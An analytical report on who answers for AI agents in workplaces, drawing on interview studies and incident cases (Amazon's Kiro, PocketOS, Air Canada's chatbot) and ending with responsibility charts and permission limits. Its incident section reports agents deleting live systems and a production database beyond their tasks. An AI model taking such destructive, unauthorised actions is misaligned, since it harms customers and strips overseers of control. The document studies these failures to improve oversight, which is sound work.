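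People outside companies also disagree about what it means to control an agent. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 698 threads from two Reddit communities, one for people running agents with OpenClaw software and the other about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo argue that both communities talked about human control but meant different things by it. OpenClaw users wanted limits on what an agent could do, such as permissions and ways to undo its actions. The Moltbook community was more concerned with whether people should trust what an agent said and who was responsible for it.

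The study's evidence for this contrast is mixed. A statistical model sorted the threads into three topics, and one analyst labelled each topic. The two communities clearly discussed different things, but the label that covers 79% of the Moltbook threads is "reliability and execution risk", which has little to do with trust in what agents say. Both communities had also been active for only about a week.

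The distinction still helps explain the complaints at Google. File permissions and approved lists limit what an agent can do, but participants who resented the agent's remarks about tone objected to it judging them at all. They would probably have objected even if it had followed every permission. A company policy that promises "human control" should therefore specify both what an agent may do and whom it may correct.

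### Who answered for the agent

One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When this participant asked it to respond less often, it agreed, but they couldn't tell where it had recorded the change.

The paper describes no incident in which anyone had to justify what the agent did. People dealt with the false comments, ignored the unwanted documents and began to watch the agent more closely. In Bovens's terms, there were several possible actors, including the administrator who chose the agent's folders and the developers who made it so active, but no forum asked any of them to explain its behaviour. This may be reasonable when the worst outcome is an embarrassing poster, but it would be a poor arrangement for an agent that can approve payments.

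Chat and document programs made it harder to hold anyone to account because they are designed on the assumption that a person made each change and can explain or reverse it. When the agent made a series of edits, people could not easily isolate them or undo them together. Qadri and colleagues recommend better tools for this and a clear chain of responsibility for each agent, but they do not propose who should be ultimately responsible.

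The consent process also worked less well than an auditor would conclude from reading only the forms, which recorded everyone's agreement. One participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages from the agent, despite the approved list. Another felt that the company had imposed it, even though every team member had signed a form. Qadri and colleagues point out that much depends on how the team's administrator sets up and explains the list.

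### Freedom that the agent has to earn

Several participants thought the agent had too much freedom from the start. A new employee usually begins with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one participant said of the agent. The same person thought a team should learn to trust what the agent did on request before letting it act unasked. Some teams created their own probation period. One team limited the agent to low-stakes tasks in its internal chats, where colleagues could correct any mistakes.

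Qadri and colleagues recommend building this into agents, so that a team can give an agent more initiative as it proves itself. One participant noticed a weakness in the comparison with a new employee. A person who is excellent at one part of a job is rarely hopeless at another, but this agent was very good at debugging and still got the social norms wrong. A company would therefore have to grant freedom task by task, since three months of accurately matching invoices to orders would be little evidence that an agent should negotiate with suppliers.

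A good record also has to be based on real checks. If the manager has stopped opening delivery notes, three months without a reported error may only mean that nobody found one. Planting errors would help show whether the manager would catch real ones. Updates to the agent would also complicate any probation period. The Google developers, for example, were using the deployment to improve their agent.

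Some reasons for restricting the agent were unrelated to its competence. One participant said that employees are paid to make decisions and should keep making them. A manager wanted to reserve some tasks for people so that they could improve and advance in their careers. Good performance by the agent can't resolve these objections, so a company should decide which tasks it wants people to keep separately from assessing which tasks the agent can do well.

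### Explaining decisions made by software

People at Google could often ignore the agent, but this was much harder for some of the 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management whom Lee and colleagues interviewed. Although most of the systems these workers used were not agents, the interviews show what it is like to answer for a decision that software made.

Customers who were refused a loan asked staff at the banks why. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer whose two similar customers received opposite decisions could only apologise. Two branch managers knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but had little opportunity to enter this in the system. Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record". The customer acts as a kind of forum, but the person giving the account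 did not make the decision and cannot change it.

In the management group, workers could depart from the system's recommendation, but they had to justify departing from it and not following it. A recruiting director said that after the system made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A similar requirement could undermine a manager's right to reject an agent's invoice drafts. If rejecting a draft requires a written reason and approving it requires one click, a busy manager has an incentive to approve. The company could reduce this imbalance by asking the manager which document they checked, whether they approve or reject the draft.

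Compliance could also be temporary. At a multinational chain, a crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then returned to their own arrangements. Workers saw the system repeatedly give some people better stations and couldn't find out why. A supply-chain analyst thought that people who ignored such a system disrupted everyone else's work. Workers also missed asking managers questions and negotiating exceptions with them, and an explanation of each assignment would not replace those conversations.

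Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, combined interviews with observation at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, experts had to present AI decisions that they couldn't easily overrule. Clients accepted these decisions more readily when the experts learned what the clients needed and adapted their explanations to those needs. This is good evidence that explaining AI decisions takes skill and time. But clients' acceptance is a doubtful measure of accountability. The bank gave its loan consultants a page of rules that only approximated the AI's reasons for refusing a loan. A consultant who presented these rules persuasively might discourage a customer from challenging a mistaken refusal.

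Doctors have more power to disagree. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes clinicians in Danish hospitals who used AI to help interpret medical images. Many formed their own view before consulting the AI. This gave them a judgement of their own to defend, though managers might mistake it for reluctance to use the technology. Tension over responsibility was greatest when the AI made the working decision, such as which patients were most urgent, and the clinician only passed it on.

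One radiology department used an AI as a second reader and encouraged clinicians to record where they disagreed with it, then discuss the patterns together. INSEAD Knowledge reports that organisations succeeded when they made room for this kind of testing rather than simply demanding compliance. The article doesn't define success or give the number of clinicians, so this is more an informed opinion than a measured result. Galsgaard and Buch similarly found that staff at two Danish hospitals developed new expertise in when to trust, question or overrule the AI.

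The clinicians' order of work could help the manager with the invoices. If the manager opened the delivery note first, they would see the figure of 40 before reading in the agent's summary that the quantities matched.

### Radiologists in 2019 and since

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Starting in January 2019, they observed more than 1,000 diagnoses over more than 500 hours. The departments used AI tools to help detect lung cancer, detect breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. The outputs of all three tools often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations.

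Radiologists in every department formed their own opinion and then clicked to display the AI's result, so a computer log would have recorded them all as using it. Only the lung specialists regularly took the result into account. When the AI marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. In the other departments, radiologists mostly ignored the AI or accepted its result without much thought.

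Lebovitz and colleagues could rule out some explanations for the difference. The tools worked in similar ways, senior and junior radiologists used them similarly, and attitudes to AI were much the same. The images differed, however. A CT scan of the lungs consists of many thin slices that a radiologist can examine from several angles, while mammograms and X-rays offer less to investigate. The lung specialists may have questioned the AI more because they had better means of doing so, which would fit Cherns's principle about responsibility and resources.

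AI in radiology has improved since 2019. Knowable Magazine reports that it now matches or exceeds physicians' performance, though the number of radiologists continues to grow. A radiologist who disagrees with such a system now has more reason to suspect that the mistake is their own. Research on how radiologists and AI work together has developed more slowly. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) reports that most studies still test the algorithms separately from the people who use them.

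An agent's conclusions are also harder to check than the output of the tools in that hospital. Each tool marked or measured something on an image that the radiologist could also look at. An agent's conclusion may depend on a dozen documents and several intermediate steps. Under US rules, the suppliers of the hospital's tools needed new approval before releasing an updated version, so the radiologists had time to learn how an unchanging system behaved. An office agent, by contrast, may change without its users knowing.

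### Unofficial work that keeps roles clear

Introducing AI creates work that job descriptions rarely mention. Much of it is checking what the AI did, explaining it, repairing any damage and telling colleagues what still needs doing. The University of Helsinki's *Do we know enough about AI in breast cancer screening?*, which discusses interviews about Danish screening, notes that estimates of AI's benefits tend to overlook this work.

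Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, listing actions it must never take, agreeing on a plan and dividing the work into small pieces that were easier to review. Few watched the agent while it worked. Each time they asked it to correct a mistake, they had to review all the code again because the correction might have changed something else.

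The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and others read test results instead of the code. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," this developer said. Romanchuk and Bondar predicted that reviewers would come to rely on tests in this way, but they expected review to collapse suddenly past a threshold. These interviews suggest instead that people review more carefully when the stakes are higher. Developers read code closely when it had to work with a complicated existing system and let agents run freely on prototypes. People may exaggerate their diligence, though, especially to researchers from their own company.

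One reason to check the work properly was having to explain it to colleagues. A developer who approved every line of code said that people in meetings would make decisions based on the developer's knowledge of how it worked. This resembles the laboratory finding that people make fewer automation errors when they must justify the accuracy of their decisions. Here, colleagues' questions created the pressure without a formal rule.

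People often have to fix problems they did not cause. At Google, developers had to deal with false comments that they had not asked the agent to make. Other staff moved conversations about hiring to private chats that the agent couldn't read. This protected the candidates but left the agent, and any colleagues who relied on its summaries, with incomplete information. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that correcting a coding agent midway through a task was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

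Telling others what the agent has and hasn't done is the easiest of these tasks to forget. When people at Google asked for help in a team chat, the agent sometimes replied first, and colleagues then assumed that someone was dealing with the problem. A participant called this a "bystander effect" and complained that nobody was helping. A person who answers such a request usually takes on some responsibility for it, so others can reasonably get on with their work. The agent's reply looked the same, but the agent had taken on no responsibility. In the invoice case, a warehouse worker who saw the agent comment on a short delivery might assume that the finance department was handling it.

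A company could make some of this work official. It could require the agent's messages to show whether a named person has taken over a problem, and count second and third reviews when it measures how much time the agent saves. It should also ask staff which repairs they already make, because many will have found workarounds that their managers don't know about, as the crew members with the scheduling system did.

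### Causes and frequency

Interviews are a poor way to find out how often an agent goes wrong. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with positive and negative views, so the share of complaints among the 17 interviewees is not a reliable estimate. People are also more likely to remember the vice-president's 16 notifications than 16 useful bug reports. The paper describes a dozen or so kinds of mishap but does not classify the 11,000 responses. The company could learn more from its own records by choosing 500 responses at random and asking the teams which ones had needed correction. If 25 had, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. Finding out how many companies have such agents requires surveys, such as Wiles and colleagues' survey of managers.

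Causes are also difficult to establish from interviews. At Google, people who felt they had chosen the agent forgave its mistakes more readily than those who felt it had been forced on them. Qadri and colleagues conclude that forced adoption makes people less willing to use an agent. The influence could also run the other way. People who dislike an agent may come to remember it as forced on them, which is a real possibility here because everyone had signed a consent form.

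One participant suspected that their team was writing less in its chat since the agent joined. The agent might have discouraged people from writing, but the team might also have reached a quieter stage of its project. If Google introduced the agent to different teams in different months, it could compare the change in each team's number of messages with the change in teams still waiting for the agent. Even a clear result might not apply elsewhere, because Google's employees are more used to experimenting with AI than most.

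A single well-described case can still disprove a general assumption. The incident with the poster showed that file permissions are not always enough to determine what an agent should share. Interviews can also reveal why people behave as they do, which a log rarely records. But people can't report a check that they skipped without noticing. The manager who signed for 400 chairs might sincerely tell an interviewer that they had reviewed the invoice, but an observer at the next desk could have seen that they never opened the delivery note.

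## Incident reports: who was blamed when an AI agent failed

At Google, the agent's mistakes were too minor for anyone to have to answer for them. When a failure costs customers money or stops a service, somebody usually has to explain it in public. Three such failures happened at Amazon, PocketOS (a small software company) and Air Canada. For each, the comparison covers what the AI was supposed to do, whose authority it acted under, which check should have stopped it, who got the blame, and which rule changed afterwards.

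### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The interruption affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes to the system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, Kiro's solution was to delete and rebuild the environment in which Cost Explorer ran.

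Kiro could do this because Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever operated them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer in this case had what Amazon later called "broader permissions than expected", so Kiro had them too. Such a change would normally also need a second person's approval, which protects a company from one employee's bad decision. This engineer did not need that approval, so Amazon lacked that protection against a bad decision by either the engineer or Kiro.

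Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. This is useful, but the request goes to the engineer already using the agent, so it can't replace a second opinion. A colleague who had read the plan might have asked whether fixing a problem with a cost tool required deleting its environment.

Amazon published a reply in February 2026 that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause. It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's shorter version, "user error, not AI error", and its claim that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". Engadget also describes a worse, 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier that disrupted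 Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon attributed that one to a bug in its automation software.

The staff's account and Amazon's are more compatible than their dispute suggests. Kiro planned the deletion, and the permissions allowed it to carry out the plan. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is the weakest part of its defence, because a person with the same permissions might never have chosen to delete anything.

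Amazon also did not specify which user made the "user error". The engineer ran Kiro, but somebody else may have set up the role that gave the engineer too much access. Managers contributed as well. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro weekly and tracked adoption closely. An engineer blamed for using a tool that management was promoting is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although Amazon did not publicly name anyone.

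After the interruption, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). In The Decoder's view, these measures fit poorly with blaming the user. A company can reasonably add a safeguard after an ordinary human mistake, but by adding it, the company accepts that the mistake alone should not have caused an outage.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. One senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, the people who decided how much freedom to give agents are harder to excuse, because Thompson's test for executives is whether they should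 have expected mistakes of that kind.

### The edited meeting note

A second dispute began in March 2026, after Amazon's retail website failed several times in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* relays reports that an outage on 2 March led to 120,000 lost orders and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million. These figures include losses from all causes, and nobody has shown that AI caused most of them.

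Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to review what had gone wrong. A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and that the later one, from before the meeting, no longer contained the reference to AI.

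The press reports don't establish who deleted the words or why. The deletion could have been a correction, if someone had re-examined the incidents and found that AI had played a part in only one of them. It could also have been an attempt to protect a technology the company was promoting to its staff and customers. A company that wants to learn from its failures could avoid this doubt by keeping earlier versions of each incident document, with a note of who changed it and on what evidence.

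The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It then published a longer statement, which Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, counts as its second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks. Amazon said that AI tools played a part in only one of the recent incidents, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and that AI did not cause that incident. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false.

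Amazon did tighten its approval rules, however. According to internal documents that several outlets described, it began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Treadwell called the approach "controlled friction". Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a Business Insider article reporting that some of the failures happened where a requirement for two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed.

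Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset if the new reviews applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. That would also be the better rule, because in the one incident that Amazon says involved an AI tool, a person made the mistake after reading the tool's advice. A rule limited to AI-written code would have missed it. The cause was also ordinary. Google's Team Agent, too, quoted outdated notes as if they were current, and having a senior engineer read more code would not have solved that problem at either company.

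The March statement is more informative than the February one. In it, Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let a mistake by its engineers spread too far. This separates the mistake from the lack of safeguards to contain it, and different people would be accountable for each.

Two reviews may catch no more errors than one if the reviewers don't read carefully. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. If the same number of changes now needs twice as many reviews from fewer people, the reviewers may end up like the approver with 400 invoices a day.

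### PocketOS and its deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On a Friday in late April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Anysphere's coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem and tried to fix it on its own. The task did not require it to touch live data.

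The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that some customers had used PocketOS for five years and could not run their businesses without it. Those customers had no part in choosing the agent or the company that hosted the data. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

Accounts of the recovery vary. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes PocketOS rebuilding what it could by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that Jake Cooper, chief executive of the hosting company Railway, helped to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. It also reports that a full reconstruction would probably take weeks. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, and a small company without that attention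 might have waited longer for help.

PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway could each have prevented the loss. PocketOS had allowed the agent to reach its live system, which the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation identifies as part of the cause. The company had also not kept a recent enough copy of its data elsewhere, so it could not restore the service without help.

Anysphere and Anthropic supplied an agent that carried out an irreversible action outside its task without asking anyone. Companies that sell coding agents can expect customers to make mistakes with permissions, so it is reasonable to want the agent to stop before a deletion. But relying on the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard than a technical limit, because nobody can be certain it will ask every time.

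Railway's system stored backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single request delete that volume, including the backups, without confirmation. Crane put more weight on this than on the model's behaviour. TechSpot notes that Railway had been encouraging customers to use AI coding agents, so it was foreseeable that a customer's agent could send a destructive request.

Crane's criticism of Railway is persuasive because the design would have been just as dangerous if a tired employee had sent the request. Amazon used almost the same argument about manual changes to defend its agent. Both arguments show that the surrounding system was unsafe, but neither excuses the agent's supplier, because an agent exposes the weakness when it attempts a deletion nobody wanted.

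Railway's share of the fault does not reduce PocketOS's either. Limited access, a pause before the deletion or a separate backup would each have prevented most of the damage, so each of the three companies can be fully answerable for the safeguard it controlled. Dividing 100 points among them, the method used in the experiments on responsibility, would suggest that one company's fault reduces another's.

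The agent also wrote a "confession" when Crane asked what had happened, as the title of Crane's post indicates. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. A record of the requests the agent sent would be more reliable and also help establish what each company's system had allowed.

### The airline and its chatbot

The Air Canada case involved a simpler system and a much smaller loss than the other two, but it is the only one in which an independent body decided who was responsible. That body was the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, and the source here is its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

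After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date of their ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the fare to be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

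Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be held liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument recorded in the decision was broader and would apparently have covered human employees as well, though people often attribute the phrase about a separate entity to the airline.

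Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also found that Moffatt had proved all five elements required for negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the information was misleading, the airline had been careless in giving it, Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and doing so had cost them money.

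The airline had also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. An employer can more reasonably expect such checks from staff than from customers, if staff have a more reliable source to check against.

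The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. (The calculation contains two small slips, both in the airline's favour, which together cost Moffatt $20. People who check documents also miss things.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether it used generative AI. The chatbot was also not an agent in the sense of taking actions in other software. Neither point affected the outcome, because the test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care over what it told customers. Rivers could therefore hold the company responsible without understanding the technology. This supports the writers who doubt that AI creates a gap in responsibility at the company level.

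The decision does not settle who was responsible inside the airline. Someone chose the chatbot, someone wrote or approved its fare information, and someone should have checked that information against the airline's policy when the policy was published or changed. The decision mentions none of these people, and the tribunal had no reason to identify them. It ordered only a payment, so Air Canada could decide whether to make anyone responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

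### Where the blame went

| | Amazon, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 | Air Canada, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Make changes to a cost-tracking system | Work in a test environment | Answer customers' questions |
| Whose authority it used | The engineer's, which was too broad | PocketOS's, including access to live data | The airline's, as part of its website |
| Check that should have applied | Approval by a second person | Confirmation before deletion, and separate backups | Comparison of the chatbot's answers with the fare policy |
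| Who got the blame | The user, according to Amazon; staff pointed to agents working without intervention | Mainly the host, according to the founder; others added the founder's own company | The airline, according to the tribunal |
| Rule that changed, or needed to | Amazon required peer review for production access | Hosts need to confirm deletions and store backups elsewhere | Air Canada said it would update the chatbot; it needed a regular check |

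Amazon and PocketOS each gave an agent far more access than its task required. That access was tolerable for a person who would hesitate before deleting something. The chatbot had no such access. It did harm because a customer reasonably believed it, so limiting its permissions would not have helped.

The first explanation in each case also suited whoever gave it. Amazon blamed the user; it sells Kiro to other companies, which GeekWire observes makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. Crane, a customer of both Cursor's maker and Railway, put most of the fault on those suppliers. Air Canada, which wanted to avoid a refund, argued that it was not liable for the chatbot and that the customer should have read another page. Brinsa warns that companies use talk of "rogue" AI as an alibi, and there is a real risk of this when a company buys its agent from another. A company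 that sells the agent has the opposite incentive, so it can end up blaming its own engineer.

This makes it hard to use the cases to support experiments on blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility to a worker whose partner was an AI. Amazon's phrase "user error" fits that finding, but the company's commercial interest would explain the phrase equally well.

People do sometimes blame themselves. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote afterwards that they had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes. Grigorev was the user, the reviewer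 and the person who had set the agent's limits, so no colleague could share the blame. In a large company, those are usually different people, and an apology from the user alone would be less informative.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a view similar to the Canadian tribunal's. In late September 2026, he warned AI companies that the people who operate "rogue" AI are accountable for it, not the tools, according to Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion article for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan concludes that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to what its autonomous agents do.

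Ferguson does not generally favour heavier regulation of AI. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. By Zweifel-Keegan's summary, Ferguson objected that the agency was stretching its authority by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. In April 2026, Ferguson told senators that the FTC would use its existing powers against deception and fraud but should not become an overall regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

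These positions are consistent if responsibility belongs to whoever puts the tool to use. A US airline would then have to answer for its chatbot, as Air Canada did. The principle is less helpful in the PocketOS case, because PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Railway each operated part of the system that destroyed the data. PocketOS's customers would most obviously turn to PocketOS. Whether PocketOS could then recover anything from the other two would depend largely on its contracts, and terms of service for coding agents tend to treat the agent's actions as the user's own.

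Zweifel-Keegan also cautions that criminal laws against hacking may not reach as far as consumer protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while legal experts say that existing US law may not cover agents that act in ways nobody intended. Members of Congress are drafting bills. Executives at companies that use agents should therefore read Ferguson's warning as a statement of how one agency intends to apply its powers, which courts could still limit.

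### Why public failures are a biased sample

All three failures became public because someone chose to speak out. Amazon's employees talked to a newspaper, Crane wrote a post that millions of people saw, and Moffatt pursued a claim for $880 without a lawyer. Most employees don't contact journalists, and most customers would give up on a sum like that. If a company pays for 400 chairs, receives 40 and quietly writes off the difference, no outsider will count it as an AI incident.

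Failures that the checks prevented are even harder to find. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database if deployed. This near miss is public only because Loker mentioned it in an interview, and the story also promotes CodeRabbit's business, which is selling code reviews. Leaving such cases out of a collection of incidents makes human review look less effective than it is, because the collection then includes the reviews that failed and hardly any that worked.

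Sudden disasters also attract more attention than slow ones. "Nine seconds" appears in the headline of nearly every article about PocketOS. An agent that misreads one invoice in a hundred for a year might cost its company more, but the incident would be hard to date.

Public databases of AI incidents don't solve these problems, because they are largely built from the same press reports. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, repeats the claim, disputed by Amazon, that there were at least two AWS outages. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the employees who spoke to the Financial Times said engineers had allowed the agent to make them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is also AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's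 record of PocketOS reproduces Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which is based on Crane's post. A researcher who treated these PocketOS reports as separate sources would count the founder's account several times.

Incident reports also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this. CodeRabbit compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written by AI as in those written by people. However, CodeRabbit has an interest in the result, and an issue in a proposed change is very different from an outage.

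A company can get a much better sample from its own records. Amazon says its Correction of Error process reviews incidents whether or not customers noticed them. A company with an invoice agent could do the same, and include drafts that managers rejected and deliveries that warehouse staff queried. For each one, it could record which check caught, or should have caught, the error and whether the person responsible for that check had the means to carry it out. It would help to record this before anyone knows how much the mistake cost, because people's explanations tend to become more guarded after a large loss.

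## Accountability protocols in law, standards and management practice

Amazon and Air Canada each learned from a failure which check they had been missing. Written protocols are meant to identify the necessary checks beforehand, and lawmakers, standards bodies and consultants have now written many for AI. These texts are good evidence of what institutions think clear roles require, but weak evidence of what people do, as the signed consent forms at Google showed.

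### Responsibility charts

The best-known tool is the RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and gives people one of four roles in each task. The "responsible" person does the work. The "accountable" person answers for the result, and the usual rule allows only one per task. People who are "consulted" give advice beforehand, and people who are "informed" hear about it afterwards.

In a RACI chart, "responsible" means only that someone has the task, so a company can list an AI agent as responsible without claiming that it deserves blame. The company can't list an agent as accountable, because an agent bears no consequences.

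The other two columns, Consulted and Informed, also need some care. A company can consult an agent much as it consults a database, but if the agent that drafted a refund also advises the person approving it, that advice is not an independent check. Informing an agent is riskier, because a message can appear to have been received when no person has read it. Something similar happened at Google, where the agent replied to requests for help and colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the requests.

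A RACI chart is also incomplete by Bovens's definition of accountability. It names an actor, but not the forum that may question the actor or the consequences that might follow. It also has no column for the means to do the job, so a manager who can't open the warehouse records can still be listed as accountable for comparing them with the invoice.

### A chart for a refund agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent for customer refunds. The agent reads the order and the warehouse's record of returned goods. It pays refunds of up to €100 by itself and drafts larger ones for a customer service adviser to decide on.

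| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the refund policy and the agent's limits | Refunds manager | Head of customer service | Finance, administrator | Advisers |
| Configure the agent and test new versions | Administrator | Head of IT | Refunds manager | Advisers, auditor |
| Pay refunds up to €100 | Agent | Refunds manager | Nobody | Customer |
| Decide refunds above €100 | Adviser, from the agent's draft | Adviser | Warehouse | Customer |
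| Set the number of drafts per adviser | Refunds manager | Head of customer service | Advisers | Finance |
| Hear appeals against refusals | A second adviser | Refunds manager | First adviser | Customer |
| Stop the agent | Whoever notices a problem | Refunds manager | Nobody | Administrator, head of customer service |
| Review a serious failure | Internal auditor | Finance director | Everyone involved | All staff who use the agent |

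Most companies would probably leave out the row about the number of drafts. Advisers would then be accountable for large refunds whether they had six minutes for each or 45 seconds, as in the invoice calculation. If the row is included, an adviser who misses an error in a rushed check can show who set the pace.

For small refunds, the refunds manager answers for payments that nobody approved individually. This is fair only if the manager regularly checks a sample, can stop the agent, and has a say in its limits. The manager should have to explain how they supervised the agent, but not why it paid a particular customer €80.

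The shop could test the chart by picking an old refund that went wrong and separately asking everyone on the chart to name the person who would have to explain it. If they give different names, the chart either contains a mistake or has not affected what people expect of each other.

### Limits, logs and the power to stop

Preventing the agent from paying €5,000 takes a limit on its permissions, enforced by ordinary software, because a chart can't stop the payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends such limits over written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It also advises against giving an agent more access than the person who authorises it has. The framework's rule that an agent should have only the access its task needs would have helped Amazon more than this one, which would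 not have helped at all because Kiro had the same access as its engineer.

Terminal 3, a company in the guidance, uses an agent for its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, and hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This is good for accountability as well as security because a particular person has to choose the limit again every month.

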